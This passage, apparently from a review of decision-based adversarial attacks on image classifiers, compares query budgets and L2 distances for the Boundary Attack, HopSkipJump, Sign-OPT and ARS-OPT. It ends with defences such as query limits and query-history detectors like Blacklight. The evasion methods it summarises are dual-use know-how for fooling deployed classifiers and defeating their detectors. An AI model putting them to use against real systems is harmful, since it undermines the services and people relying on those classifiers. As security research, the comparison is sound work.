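Current papers use small budgets because queries cost money and attract attention. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so 1.2 million queries for one photograph would have taken about 11 hours. In a paper from the end of 2025, Xu and colleagues allow up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) allow between 500 and 5,000 for targeted attacks in *GuidedRay*, and Liu and colleagues focus on budgets below 100.

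Xu and colleagues compare their attacks with 13 others, including the biased Boundary Attack but not the plain one. The table gives some of their mean L2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for an Inception-v4 network with 268,203 inputs:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
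| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT, probes in 9,408 dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| ARS-OPT with two substitute networks | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |

The biased walk is far ahead of HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries but behind it at the end. In the targeted test, HopSkipJump overtakes it between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, which fits Brunner and colleagues' remark that their step-size rule wastes queries from about the 10,000th on.

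Momentum alone doesn't explain the best scores. In the untargeted test, plain ARS-OPT ends slightly behind Sign-OPT, although it is clearly ahead on a second network, a Swin Transformer (7.21 against 9.90). Restricting the probes to 9,408 dimensions more than halves the final untargeted distance, a larger gain than momentum gives on either network. Substitute networks help most when the query budget is smallest.

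Later papers cite the plain Boundary Attack mainly for historical reasons, but still use its biased version as a baseline. Yuan and colleagues credit the original with introducing the label-only setting, and Liu and colleagues call it pioneering but extremely inefficient with queries. Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a first check on a new defence. It also needs no gradient and finds a usable adversarial image much sooner.

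Every attack in this line still has to query images near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender could therefore limit such queries, or add an "unknown" class for images on which the classifier has low confidence. Defenders have also begun to record past queries to spot attacks. Liu and colleagues report that one such defence, Blacklight, detected none of their attacks.
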